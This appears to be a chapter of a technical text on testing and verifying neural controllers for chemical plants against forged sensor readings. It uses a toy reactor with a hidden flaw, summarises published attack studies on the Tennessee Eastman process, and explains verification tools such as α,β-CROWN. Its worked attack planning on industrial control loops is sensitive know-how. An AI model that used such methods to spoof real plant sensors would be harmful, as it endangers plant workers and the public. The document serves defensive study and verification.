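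ICS-CERT notes that disabling an SIS does not by itself disrupt a healthy process. Physical harm becomes possible when someone attacks the process at the same time. On the reactor, Triton would remove the factor of 0.005, and forged readings could cause the dangerous event. No choice of d can represent Triton's effect on the SIS, because d changes only what the controller reads. A certificate for the neural controller can limit how often the reactor needs its trip, but the plant needs separate evidence that nobody has altered the trip logic its engineers installed.

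## Searching for damaging sensor readings by simulated attack

Errors of up to 2 °C can move the small reactor by at most 2.4 °C. Deriving this bound took only a few lines of algebra because the controller follows one simple rule between its stops. A network with thousands of trained parameters has no such rule, so engineers usually begin by looking for a failure. They connect the controller to a simulator, feed it false readings and see how close the process comes to its limits. This search for a concrete case that breaks a safety property is called falsification.

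In a test of T steps, the attacker chooses the errors d₁ to d_T from the perturbation set, the simulator computes the run, and the safety formula gives the run's margin. The task is then

minimise margin(run produced by d₁, …, d_T), with every d_t in the perturbation set

A single run with a negative margin is a failure, at least in the simulated plant. Finding one can be hard because there are so many possible error sequences. Even five possible errors at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion, so every practical method needs a way to choose which sequences to try.

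### A reactor controller with a hidden spike

Suppose that training has left a flaw in the reactor's controller. Between readings of 2.99 and 3.01 °C, a triangular spike adds up to 6.8 to the command before the stops clip it:

u = clip(−0.6y + s(y)), where s(y) = 6.8 × max(0, 1 − |y − 3| / 0.01)

Three extra hidden units are enough to produce the spike:

s(y) = 680 × [ReLU(y − 2.99) − 2 ReLU(y − 3) + ReLU(y − 3.01)]

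At a reading of 3 °C, the controller should command 1.8 units of cooling, but the spike adds 6.8 to the output of −1.8, so it commands full heating (5 units) instead. Outside the narrow band of readings affected by the spike, it behaves exactly like the original and like a conventional proportional controller with the same gain, so any extra damage under the same attack comes from the spike.

### Gradient attacks on one reading

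The gradient of a network's output is a list of numbers, one per reading, that give how fast the output changes when that reading changes slightly. A white-box attacker, meaning one who has a copy of the network's trained numbers, can compute the gradient cheaply and push every reading in the harmful direction at once:

δ = ε × sign(∇L(y))

L measures the harm the attacker wants to cause, such as the distance between the new action and the normal one, and ε is the largest change allowed to each reading. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and cuts the total change to any reading back to ε if it exceeds that limit.

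On the reactor, the slope outside the spike is −0.6 wherever the command is between its stops. The steps therefore lead to a reading that is 2 °C too low, and repeating this every minute gives the earlier result of 2.4 °C. The spike does not affect the gradient unless the search starts on it, so attackers often restart from random points. When the true temperature is between 1 and 5 °C, the spike takes up 0.02 °C of the 4 °C range open to the attacker. Each restart then has a 0.5% chance of landing on the spike, and 100 restarts have a 39% chance of landing on it at least once.

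An attacker without access to the network's weights can train a substitute. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained one on a controller's past observations and actions, then used the substitute's gradients to design an attack. The attack worked on the original controller, but it needed larger distortions than a white-box attack for a similar effect.

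Some attackers may control only one transmitter. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) altered a single variable at a time to make learned classifiers misidentify faults. This attack succeeded nearly as often as the strongest gradient attack that could change every variable on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, and more often on steel-plate data. The study had no control loop, so it shows that the attack can cause wrong diagnoses but does not measure the effect on the process.

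### Why the largest change of action may do little harm

When the reactor is 2 °C above its set-point, a reading that is 2 °C too low makes the controller reduce cooling by 1.2 units, and a reading that is 2 °C too high makes it add 1.2 units. Both errors change the action equally, but only the first brings the reactor closer to its trip.

Broda-Milian and colleagues measured how large this difference can be. Their learned controller charged and discharged a battery in a simulated building, using recorded weather and demand data, and they scored its electricity use relative to the same building without a learned controller. The score was 0.88 with correct readings. Attacks that aimed only to change the action succeeded at about 99% of steps but raised the score to just 0.91 in one version and 0.93 in another, because even a slightly different charging rate counts as a changed action, though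 it hardly affects electricity use.

They then trained a second controller to waste as much electricity as possible, and forged readings that made the first controller copy it. The score rose to 3.27. This attack needed distortions about ten times as large, including temperature readings that were wrong by several degrees at every step, so an operator could easily have noticed it.

A third attack aimed to make the controller discharge when it should charge, and the reverse. Against a controller with a continuous range of outputs, it reversed 95.7% of decisions, compared with 27% for an ordinary gradient attack with the same limit on each reading. Electricity use rose from 1.02 to 1.24, which is 24% more than the building would have used with no learned controller at all. A controller with 20 fixed charging levels held up much better, at 0.89 and 0.96 under the same two attacks. (The two controllers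 also used different training algorithms, but Broda-Milian and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fixed levels.)

Electricity use measures performance, but *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) makes a similar point about safety, using the margins of signal temporal logic. Suppose a robot must reach a target and avoid hazards on the way. Before the robot arrives, its target margin is negative and its hazard margin is positive. The combined margin is the smaller of the two, so it equals the target margin. An attacker who lowers the combined margin therefore delays the robot without steering it into a hazard.

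Jiang and colleagues attack the hazard margin directly. At each step they calculate which action would bring the next state closest to a violation, then use gradient steps to find false readings that make the controller output that action. They compared this with several earlier attacks, including one by Huan Zhang and colleagues that changes the action as much as possible. The table gives the share of simulated runs that broke the safety limit at the largest perturbation they tested.

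| Simulated system | No attack | Largest change of action | Attack on the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding hazards | under 2% | 11.4% | 74.6% |
| Car inside a circular wall | under 2% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| DC motor | under 1% | 16.4% | 46.0% |
| Bicycle | under 1% | 20.0% | 46.2% |

In the last column, the attacker knew both the controller and the equations of the process, which gave it some unfair advantage. An attacker who knew only the controller still caused violations in 62.4% of the robot's runs and 41.2% of the motor's, and one who knew neither caused them in 38.6% and 22.4%. The choice of goal matters a great deal here. At the smallest perturbation size, the gap was much narrower, at 5.6% against 3.6% for the robot.

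### Planning a whole sequence of readings

An attacker can also plan ahead. In the original reactor loop, x_next = 0.5x − 0.6d, so an error at step t contributes

−0.6 × 0.5^(T−1−t) × d_t

to the temperature at step T. To make the reactor as hot as possible, the attacker gives each error the sign of its coefficient. This rule gives the two worst cases already found: a constant bias in this loop, and an error that switches sign every minute when the gain is 1.6.

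*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) extends this rule to neural controllers. The method approximates the network by a linear function, calculates how an error at each step would affect the final value of a chosen quantity, and sets each error to its largest allowed size in the harmful direction. According to the published version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, this significantly outperformed an exhaustive random search. But the rule doesn't account for behavior that the linear function leaves out. With a slope of −0.6, it would produce a constant bias for the spiked controller too and miss the spike.

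An attacker who knows about the spike can do far more with the same 2 °C errors:

| Minute | True temperature | Error | Reading | Command | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | +1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | +1.80 | 3.00 | +5.00 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 6.32 | +0.27 | 6.59 | −3.95 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | +5.00 | 8.30 |
| 4 | 8.30 | −1.42 | 6.88 | −4.13 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 | +5.00 | 10.50 |

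The reactor reaches 10.5 °C instead of 2.4 °C. It cannot get hotter, because a 2 °C error can bring the reading down to the spike's peak only from 5 °C or below, and full heating from 5 °C gives 1.1 × 5 + 5 = 10.5 °C. At minute 3 the attacker leaves the reading unchanged because the true temperature is already on the spike.

At minute 2, the attacker makes the reading too high, so the controller cools the reactor more than it should. This extra cooling prepares the reactor for the next two attacks, although it looks like a mistake on its own. If the attacker instead made each next temperature as high as possible, the peak would be 9.8 °C.

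The planned attack still does not cause a trip, but it reduces the margin to the trip limit from 17.6 °C to 9.5 °C. It also lowers the smallest error that can reach the limit from about 16.7 °C to 10.6 °C. An engineer who relied on the conventional controller's figure would overestimate the plant's tolerance by more than half.

For larger systems, nobody can write such a plan by hand. One option is to train a worst-case adversary by reinforcement learning. The controller stays fixed, while the adversary chooses the false readings and is rewarded when the controller does badly. Because training maximises the total reward over a run, the adversary can learn to take a harmless step now if it leads to more damage later. Jiang and colleagues use a related method when they lack the equations of the process. They train a second controller to violate the safety limit, then forge readings that make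 the original controller copy the second one's actions.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks borrowed from supervised learning do limited long-term damage because they ignore time and disturb every reading indiscriminately. Their adversary combines reinforcement learning with gradients to identify the most important readings at each moment. In their robotics experiments, it degraded controllers more than earlier attacks did.

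*Zero-One Attack* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of search, running a gradient-free outer search around an inner search that uses the network's gradient. The inner search keeps the number of variables in the outer search small, which matters because gradient-free searches slow down badly as that number grows. The paper tests the attack on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose controller had the strongest known defence against false readings. The attack degraded the robot's performance 195% more than the best previous attack, and 522% more when it could also vary the exact moment at which the controller ran. Performance was measured by the robot's reward, so these results are evidence about the defence but not direct evidence about plant safety limits. The timing result also matters when choosing the perturbation set, because a test that alters only readings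 would miss this effect.

### Letting bounds guide the search

A search wastes most of its effort on runs that were never dangerous. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) rules out large groups of runs before simulating any of them. Its controllers are ordinary programs, and its neural network imitates the plant.

One test case is a water tank whose control program has four branches, so it can follow more than a million sequences of branches over ten control steps. Tsujio and colleagues calculate the range of commands each branch can produce, then compute upper and lower bounds on the safety margin for groups of sequences. If a group's lower bound is positive, every run in it is safe, and they discard the group. A standard falsification program then searches the remaining groups for a starting state and a series of sensor errors that break the safety limit.

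They report that the guidance cut search time by up to 98.27%. An unguided search reached its three-hour limit without finding any of the failures that needed a long sequence of branches. On a second test case, a car engine, they also repaired the controller between searches. The first version could exceed its speed limit, so they added a safety mode. About a minute of searching then found a new failure in the switch to that mode. After another repair, a 17-minute search found no failures.

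That last result is weaker than a proof. Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge that the final search is partly random and can miss failures. The discarded groups are safe only if the error of the neural plant model stays within an assumed bound, which the method takes as an input. Their study also did not model a safety trip.

The same idea would work very well on the spiked reactor. Suppose an engineer is looking for readings above the set-point at which the controller orders heating, and can calculate the exact range of commands over any interval of readings. The engineer starts with the interval from 0 to 50 °C, halves it repeatedly, and each time keeps a half whose range of commands includes heating. After twelve halvings, the interval is about 0.012 °C wide. If the calculated bounds on the commands were loose, many harmless intervals would also appear dangerous, and the method would save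 less work.

### Attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process

The attack studies closest to an industrial plant mostly use conventional controllers. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos altered sensor readings on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and drove the reactor pressure past 3,000 kPa within about two hours. The controllers were conventional, and the learned component was a detector that predicted each critical reading from the other measurements and the control commands.

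They warn that such a pressure could cause an explosion, but they do not discuss a trip, although the benchmark's shutdown limit is 3,000 kPa. With a working SIS and a correct pressure reading, the attack would have led only to lost production.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared neural detectors with conventional linear ones by searching for the largest change an attacker could make to a critical reading without raising an alarm. The neural detectors predicted readings more accurately in normal operation, but they tended to let the attacker make larger changes, often much larger. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore did not indicate how well a detector would perform under attack. This finding concerns detectors and may not carry over to controllers.

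In *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems Using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation*, Tuptuk and Hailes (2020) attacked the same process, again with conventional controllers, with its automatic shutdown included. They froze signals, replayed old ones, or substituted the lowest or highest value seen in normal operation. Forging one feed-flow reading in this way shut the plant down in all 500 runs, after 31 to 39 minutes, but forging the purge-rate reading never caused a shutdown.

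They then combined attacks on several sensors and actuators. Of 442,125 random combinations, 18.5% shut the plant down within an hour. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the most successful attacks so far, produced 35,658 combinations, and 86% of them shut the plant down within an hour. This comparison slightly overstates the evolutionary search's advantage, because the search generates many variants of attacks that already work. The fastest random combination took 9.5 minutes and the fastest evolved ones took about 8.3, so random search came close to the worst case on this process.

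The choice of goal also affects which attacks a search finds. When Tuptuk and Hailes replaced the reactor-pressure reading with its highest normal value, the plant never shut down, but its operating cost tripled. In a search for shutdowns, that attack would have counted as a failure.

### What the experiments leave out

These studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Learned component | Trip modelled | Setting |
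|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Attack detector | Not discussed | Simulated chemical process |
| Tuptuk and Hailes | None in the shutdown attacks | Yes | Simulated chemical process |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Controller | No | Simulated building |
| Jiang and colleagues | Controller | No | Simulated robots, motor and bicycle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Controller | No | Robotics experiments |
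| Bak and colleagues | Controller | No | Simulated robot |
| Tsujio and colleagues | Model of the plant | No | Simulated tank and engine |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Fault classifier | No | Process datasets |

None of them attacks a learned controller on a chemical process with a trip. Alhazmi's 2026 experiment had a learned supervisor and a simulated trip, but no false readings. Studies of such an attack appear to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026, and there may be none. There also seems to be no comparison of a neural controller with a PID controller under the same attack on the same process. Researchers could run one on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, since it already has conventional controllers and shutdown limits.

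Evidence from real plants is also limited. Tuptuk and Hailes list attacks on industrial systems up to 2020, including Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and an attack that caused "massive" damage at a German steel mill. Ghafouri and colleagues describe corrupted sensor readings as a crucial part of Stuxnet, so attackers have already used false readings against a working plant. But no publicly reported incident appears to involve someone using them to mislead a neural controller. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few plants use them, and an operator who traced a trip to a strange reading might never publish it or even recognise it as an attack.

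### What a failed search proves

Suppose an engineer tests the spiked controller on 1,000 random readings between −50 and 50 °C. Each has a chance of 0.02/100, or 0.0002, of landing on the spike, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 18%

The other 82% of the time, the test finds nothing. The engineer can then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of readings in this range would trigger a fault. That is correct, but an attacker who knows where the spike is can hit it with one reading. The spike takes up only 0.02% of the range, so the test would need about 15,000 readings to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

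Random testing in the closed loop is better at finding this flaw. If every reading has a random error of up to 2 °C, a reading lands on the spike about once in 30 hours of simulated operation, so a week-long simulation would very probably include a hit. The engineer would still underestimate the danger, because a single hit from the normal band can raise the temperature to 7.6 °C at most, while the planned attack reaches 10.5 °C by combining several well-timed hits.

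Larger controllers show a similar gap between random and guided search. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared random tests with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the margins of earlier runs to choose the next one. The tests used learned controllers on simulated systems with no trip. They shifted each system's true state instead of its sensor readings, so the results are more relevant to search methods than to sensor attacks.

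| Simulated system | Unsafe runs, random search | Unsafe runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| F16 aircraft | 0.01% | 2.60% |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% |

An engineer who ran only the random tests on the helicopter would have reported almost no failures. A stronger search can also overturn the result of a guided search, as Bak and colleagues' did for the best-defended robot controller.

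A failed search therefore proves that the tested runs were safe in that simulator. If the engineer chose the runs at random, it can also support a statement about how common failures are. Neither result covers the readings between the tested ones unless the engineer knows how fast the command can change from one reading to the next. The original controller's command changes by at most 0.6 per degree, so tests at every whole degree would closely limit what the command could be in between. On the spike, the command changes by about 680 per degree, so the same tests could miss it.

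## Bounding the network's output over a range of readings

Random testing finds the spiked controller's flaw only if one of the tested readings is inside the spike. A verifier calculates limits that the network's output cannot cross for any reading in a range, so the limits account for even a narrow spike that random tests could miss.

The engineer first writes the requirement as a function f that is positive wherever the requirement holds. For example, if the controller should always cool the reactor when the reading is between 1 and 5 °C, then f is −u, where u is the controller's output and negative values mean cooling. The verifier then computes a lower bound on f over that range. A positive bound proves that the controller meets the requirement throughout the range, but a negative bound is inconclusive, because the controller may really fail or the bound may be too loose.

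Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN in this way. They combine several requirements with the same rules as the margins of signal temporal logic, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". Both operations can be built from ReLUs, for example

max(p, q) = ½ × [p + q + ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)]

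so the requirement becomes a few extra neurons at the end of the network.

### Passing intervals through the network

The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces every number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper limit. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and can vary by r either way, the layer's sums lie within

W c + b ± |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

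Suppose the reactor is 3 °C above its set-point and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 °C. The original controller, u = ReLU(5 − 0.6y) − ReLU(−5 − 0.6y) − 5, then receives a reading between 1 and 5 °C above the set-point.

| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading y | 1 | 5 |
| 5 − 0.6y | 2 | 4.4 |
| ReLU(5 − 0.6y) | 2 | 4.4 |
| −5 − 0.6y | −8 | −5.6 |
| ReLU(−5 − 0.6y) | 0 | 0 |
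| Command u | −3.0 | −0.6 |

The upper limit on the command is negative, so the controller cools the reactor for every reading in the range. The limits are exact here because the first neuron is on and the second is off throughout the range.

With the spike added, the method no longer gives a useful bound. The spike is 680 × [ReLU(y − 2.99) − 2 ReLU(y − 3) + ReLU(y − 3.01)], and over the same readings the three ReLUs range from 0 to 2.01, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.99. Combining these ranges gives a maximum of 680 × (2.01 − 0 + 1.99) = 2,720 and a minimum of 680 × (0 − 4 + 0) = −2,720. The bounds on the command before clipping are therefore −2,723 and about 2,719. After clipping, they are −5 and 5, which the engineer already knew from the equipment's limits.

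The true value of the spike is always between 0 and 6.8. Interval propagation gets 2,720 because it lets y be 5 in the first and third terms and at most 3 in the second, although y is the same reading in all three. Errors like this grow quickly in networks with many layers, where each neuron depends on the same few inputs through many paths.

### Straight-line bounds for an undecided neuron

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers, which preserves the neurons' dependence on their shared input. If a neuron is always on or always off over the range, its output is already a linear function of its input. Only a neuron whose input can have either sign needs an approximation.

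For readings between 6 and 10 °C, the input z = 5 − 0.6y of the controller's first neuron runs from −1 to 1.4. The tightest straight line above the ReLU passes through its values at the two ends, so its slope is 1.4 / 2.4 ≈ 0.583:

a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.583 × (z + 1)

Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a valid line below.

| z | ReLU(z) | Upper line | Lower line, a = 0 | Lower line, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
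| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.167 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Substituting the upper line into the controller gives u ≤ −1.5 − 0.35y, which is −3.6 at 6 °C and lower everywhere else in the range. The lower line gives u ≥ −5 when a = 0 and a looser but still correct bound, u ≥ −6, when a = 1. The original method of this kind, CROWN, sets a to 0 or 1 by a simple rule that gives the worse value for this neuron. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves the slopes (the α in its name) by gradient steps, much as training improves weights.

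In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. At each layer, it replaces every undecided neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of that neuron's weight, until only a linear function of the readings remains. The largest and smallest values of such a function over a box of readings are easy to find.

The bound on the spike improves only modestly at first. Over readings from 1 to 5 °C, all three of the spike's neurons are undecided. The upper lines of the first and third add up to y − 1, and the second, which has a negative weight, contributes −2a(y − 3). With a = 0.5, the sum is 2 for every reading, so the spike is at most 680 × 2 = 1,360, which is half the interval result but still far beyond the stops.

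### Splitting the problem until it is settled

When a bound is too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. It discards the cases it can prove safe and splits the rest again. A verifier can split the range of readings, or it can split on an undecided neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

Suppose the verifier splits the spike's middle neuron, ReLU(y − 3). This one split is enough:

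- If the neuron is off, the reading is at most 3 °C and the third neuron is off too. The straight-line bound on the command becomes 2.8y − 3.4.
- If the neuron is on, the reading is at least 3 °C and the first neuron is on too. The bound becomes 17 − 4y.

Both upper bounds reach their maximum of 5 at a reading of exactly 3 °C. The verifier runs the network on that reading, gets full heating and reports the reading as a counterexample. Combining these upper bounds with the lower bounds from the same two cases gives a range of −3.0 to 5.0 for the spiked controller's command at readings between 1 and 5 °C, whereas the original's command stays below zero.

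Splitting the range further shows that the controller heats only for readings between about 2.993 and 3.007 °C and cools everywhere else in the range. Above 3.01 °C the spike's three terms cancel exactly. Linear bounds capture this cancellation in a single piece, while interval propagation would have to cut the readings from 3.01 to 5 °C into more than 1,100 pieces to prove that the controller cools there.

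In a network with several layers, the condition that a deep neuron is on is not a simple linear constraint on the readings. β-CROWN includes these conditions in the bound through further adjustable numbers, the β in α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound, running on graphics processors that can bound many cases at once.

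Mixed-integer programming reaches exact answers by a similar route. It describes each undecided neuron with a switch b that is either 0 or 1. For an input z between −1 and 1.4, the neuron's output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 1.4b, h ≤ z + 1 − b

These conditions force h to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal z when b is 1. A general-purpose optimizer then searches for the reading that minimizes f. It usually starts by letting b take fractional values, which reproduces the upper line with slope 0.583, and then branches on the switches. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for some smaller networks.

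### Sound, complete and slow in the worst case

All of these methods are sound, meaning they never classify an unsafe controller as safe, provided the software has no bugs and handles rounding correctly. A method is complete if it also reaches a definite answer in every case, given enough time.

| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Search that treats "nothing found" as safe | No | No |
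| Interval propagation | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN, α-CROWN) | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes |

(Randomized smoothing, which gives guarantees that hold with a stated probability, comes in a later section.)

SobolBox, which took part in the 2025 competition, is an example of the first row. It samples and optimizes over the inputs and can report a requirement as proved when it finds no failure. On a set of 1,080 requirements for sentence classifiers, it reported 795 as proved. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at most 433 could be true.

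Complete verification can require a lot of computation because a network with n undecided neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Bounds usually rule out nearly all of them early, but no known method can guarantee this for every network.

The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". It is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this clause:

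ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem with one neuron per clause, which outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it does not. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds. Because the inputs could also be fractions, a second output adds up terms such as ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.5), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 could solve 3-SAT quickly. Exact checking of ReLU networks is therefore NP-hard.

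This describes the worst case. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all of them.

### How large a network current tools can check

The competition, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same questions, sets a time limit for each question, and lets entrants choose among cloud computers that cost the same. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2025, when it came first. A question counts as settled if the tool proved the requirement or found a counterexample.

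| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability check for a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
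| Power-grid settings | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| Image classifier, vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of that network's questions let only a few pixels change, but it failed to answer more than a third of the questions about the much smaller vision transformer. The transformer and CIFAR-100 results understate what the tool can do, because the organizers of both tests had removed the questions that basic CROWN could already answer.

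The aircraft-component network is the closest match to a plant under attack. It estimates wear from a time series of sensor readings. In its robustness questions, between 2 and 16 of the inputs can change by 5% to 40%, which is similar to an intruder substantially altering the few channels they control. Six of the seven tools answered all 62 questions.

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. These 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, give turn advice to aircraft. In the first study of them, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2025, three tools completed every check within a limit of about two minutes. One of them, nnenum, needed less than two seconds for each of the first few. Engineers can now repeat these checks without a research team, since MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks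 Using α,β-CROWN* gives instructions for running that verifier on the networks from MATLAB.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, up from seven the year before, and 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write Vibecheck over two months. The competition also adopted a more expressive language for requirements, in which one question can refer to two copies of the same network. An engineer can use this to ask whether any two readings within 2 °C of each other, anywhere in the operating range, can produce commands more than 1.2 apart.

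No network in either competition comes from a process plant, and none of the tests models a trip. The tests are calculations on stored networks, some of them controllers but most of them classifiers or predictors. Even so, a neural controller with a few readings and a few hundred neurons is about the size of ACAS Xu, so exact answers about its individual decisions should often be practical. A controller that read all 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process would have somewhat more inputs than the sentence classifier, whose questions each had a 20-second limit.

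The computation required falls much further when exact answers aren't needed. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated rover with no trip, steered by a learned controller with three inputs and two layers of 128 neurons. They allowed position errors of up to 0.5 m and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians, and used α,β-CROWN to bound the steering command at each of a million rover states. This took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor, or 17 microseconds per state. The bounds were sound but loose. In a larger version of the experiment, they could prove safety from fewer starting states for the network than for the conventional controller it imitated, partly because of this looseness and partly because the imitation was imperfect.

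Even a small network can be slow to check if the check is complicated. Junnarkar and colleagues' controller for a simulated pendulum, again with no trip, has only eight neurons, but each check also includes the pendulum's equations, the possible disturbances and usually a second network that forms part of the proof. They took between 9 and 99 minutes to find the largest region of states they could certify.

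Their results also show how much a verifier leaves undecided, which is rarely measured. For their best controller in one experiment, gradient attacks found no failure in a region of area 13.1 (in radians times radians per second), and α,β-CROWN certified an area of 12.5. The true area lies between the two, and Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looseness in the bounds. An older technique, which replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a quadratic inequality, can be far looser. For the controller they started from, it certified an area of only 0.16, while α,β-CROWN certified 8.2.

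### A certificate for one decision

If the reactor is 3 °C above its set-point and the reading is wrong by at most 2 °C, the exact range of the original controller's command is −3.0 to −0.6. The correct reading would give −1.8, so the attacker can change this command by at most 1.2.

The certificate covers only the stated errors. A forged reading of −10 °C makes the controller heat at full power without contradicting the proof. The certificate also covers only the stated readings. One minute later, the temperature is between 0.3 and 2.7 °C, and the next command needs a separate bound.

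With few inputs, an engineer can cover the whole operating range with a grid. Lin and colleagues used 100 values for each of three quantities. With six quantities, a grid this fine would have 10¹² points and take about 200 days at the same speed, and with 41 it would be infeasible. Branch and bound scales better than a uniform grid because it divides the range only where the bounds are too loose.

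Even a bound that holds for every reading describes one command at a time, while the process carries the effect of each command into the next minute. In the original loop, the effects of a steady 2 °C error add up as 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + … to the 2.4 °C found earlier. The total depends on the loop as well as on the size of each change, as other values of the controller's gain show:

| Gain | Largest change in one command | Largest deviation in temperature |
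|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 6 °C |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | No limit |
| 0 | 0 | No limit once the temperature leaves the set-point |

The controllers become more robust from top to bottom when judged by single commands. An engineer who used only this measure would choose the last one, which is the worst. It ignores its readings, so no attack can change its output, but it lets the reactor run away.

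Whether a change in the command is harmful also depends on the set-point. At the usual set-point, a reading 2 °C too low raises the temperature by 1.2 °C in the first minute, which leaves it almost 19 °C below the trip limit. If operators moved the set-point to 1 °C below the trip limit to increase the reactor's output, the same false reading would trip the reactor within a minute, although the certificate for the command would be identical.

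For a learned detector, the important limit is the alarm threshold. Suppose a flame detector raises the alarm when its score exceeds 0.5, and a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation can lower the score by more than 0.02. A fire that scores 0.9 will still set off the alarm, but one that scores 0.51 may not. The engineer should therefore use the verifier to prove that the score stays above 0.5 for each fire, rather than that it changes little.

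## Proving that the whole loop stays within its limits

Bounds on single commands are not enough to prove that the reactor never trips. An engineer has to treat the controller and the process together and cover every sequence of false readings in the perturbation set. The closed loop is

x_next = f(x, π(x + d)), with d in D

where π is the controller, f is the model of the process and D is the perturbation set. On the reactor, f(x, u) = 1.1x + u, and D contains every error from −2 to 2 °C.

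Engineers prove such a loop safe in two main ways. With reachability, they start from a set of possible states and compute every state the loop could reach at each step. With invariance, they look for a set of states that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and that the loop cannot leave. The algebra that gave the 2.4 °C bound was an invariance proof.

### Pushing a set of temperatures forward

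If X is the set of states the loop could be in now, the set one step later is

X_next = { f(x, π(x + d)) : x in X, d in D }

The engineer repeats this calculation T times. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, no attacker limited to D can make the plant leave its safe limits within T steps.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear process with a neural controller. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set.

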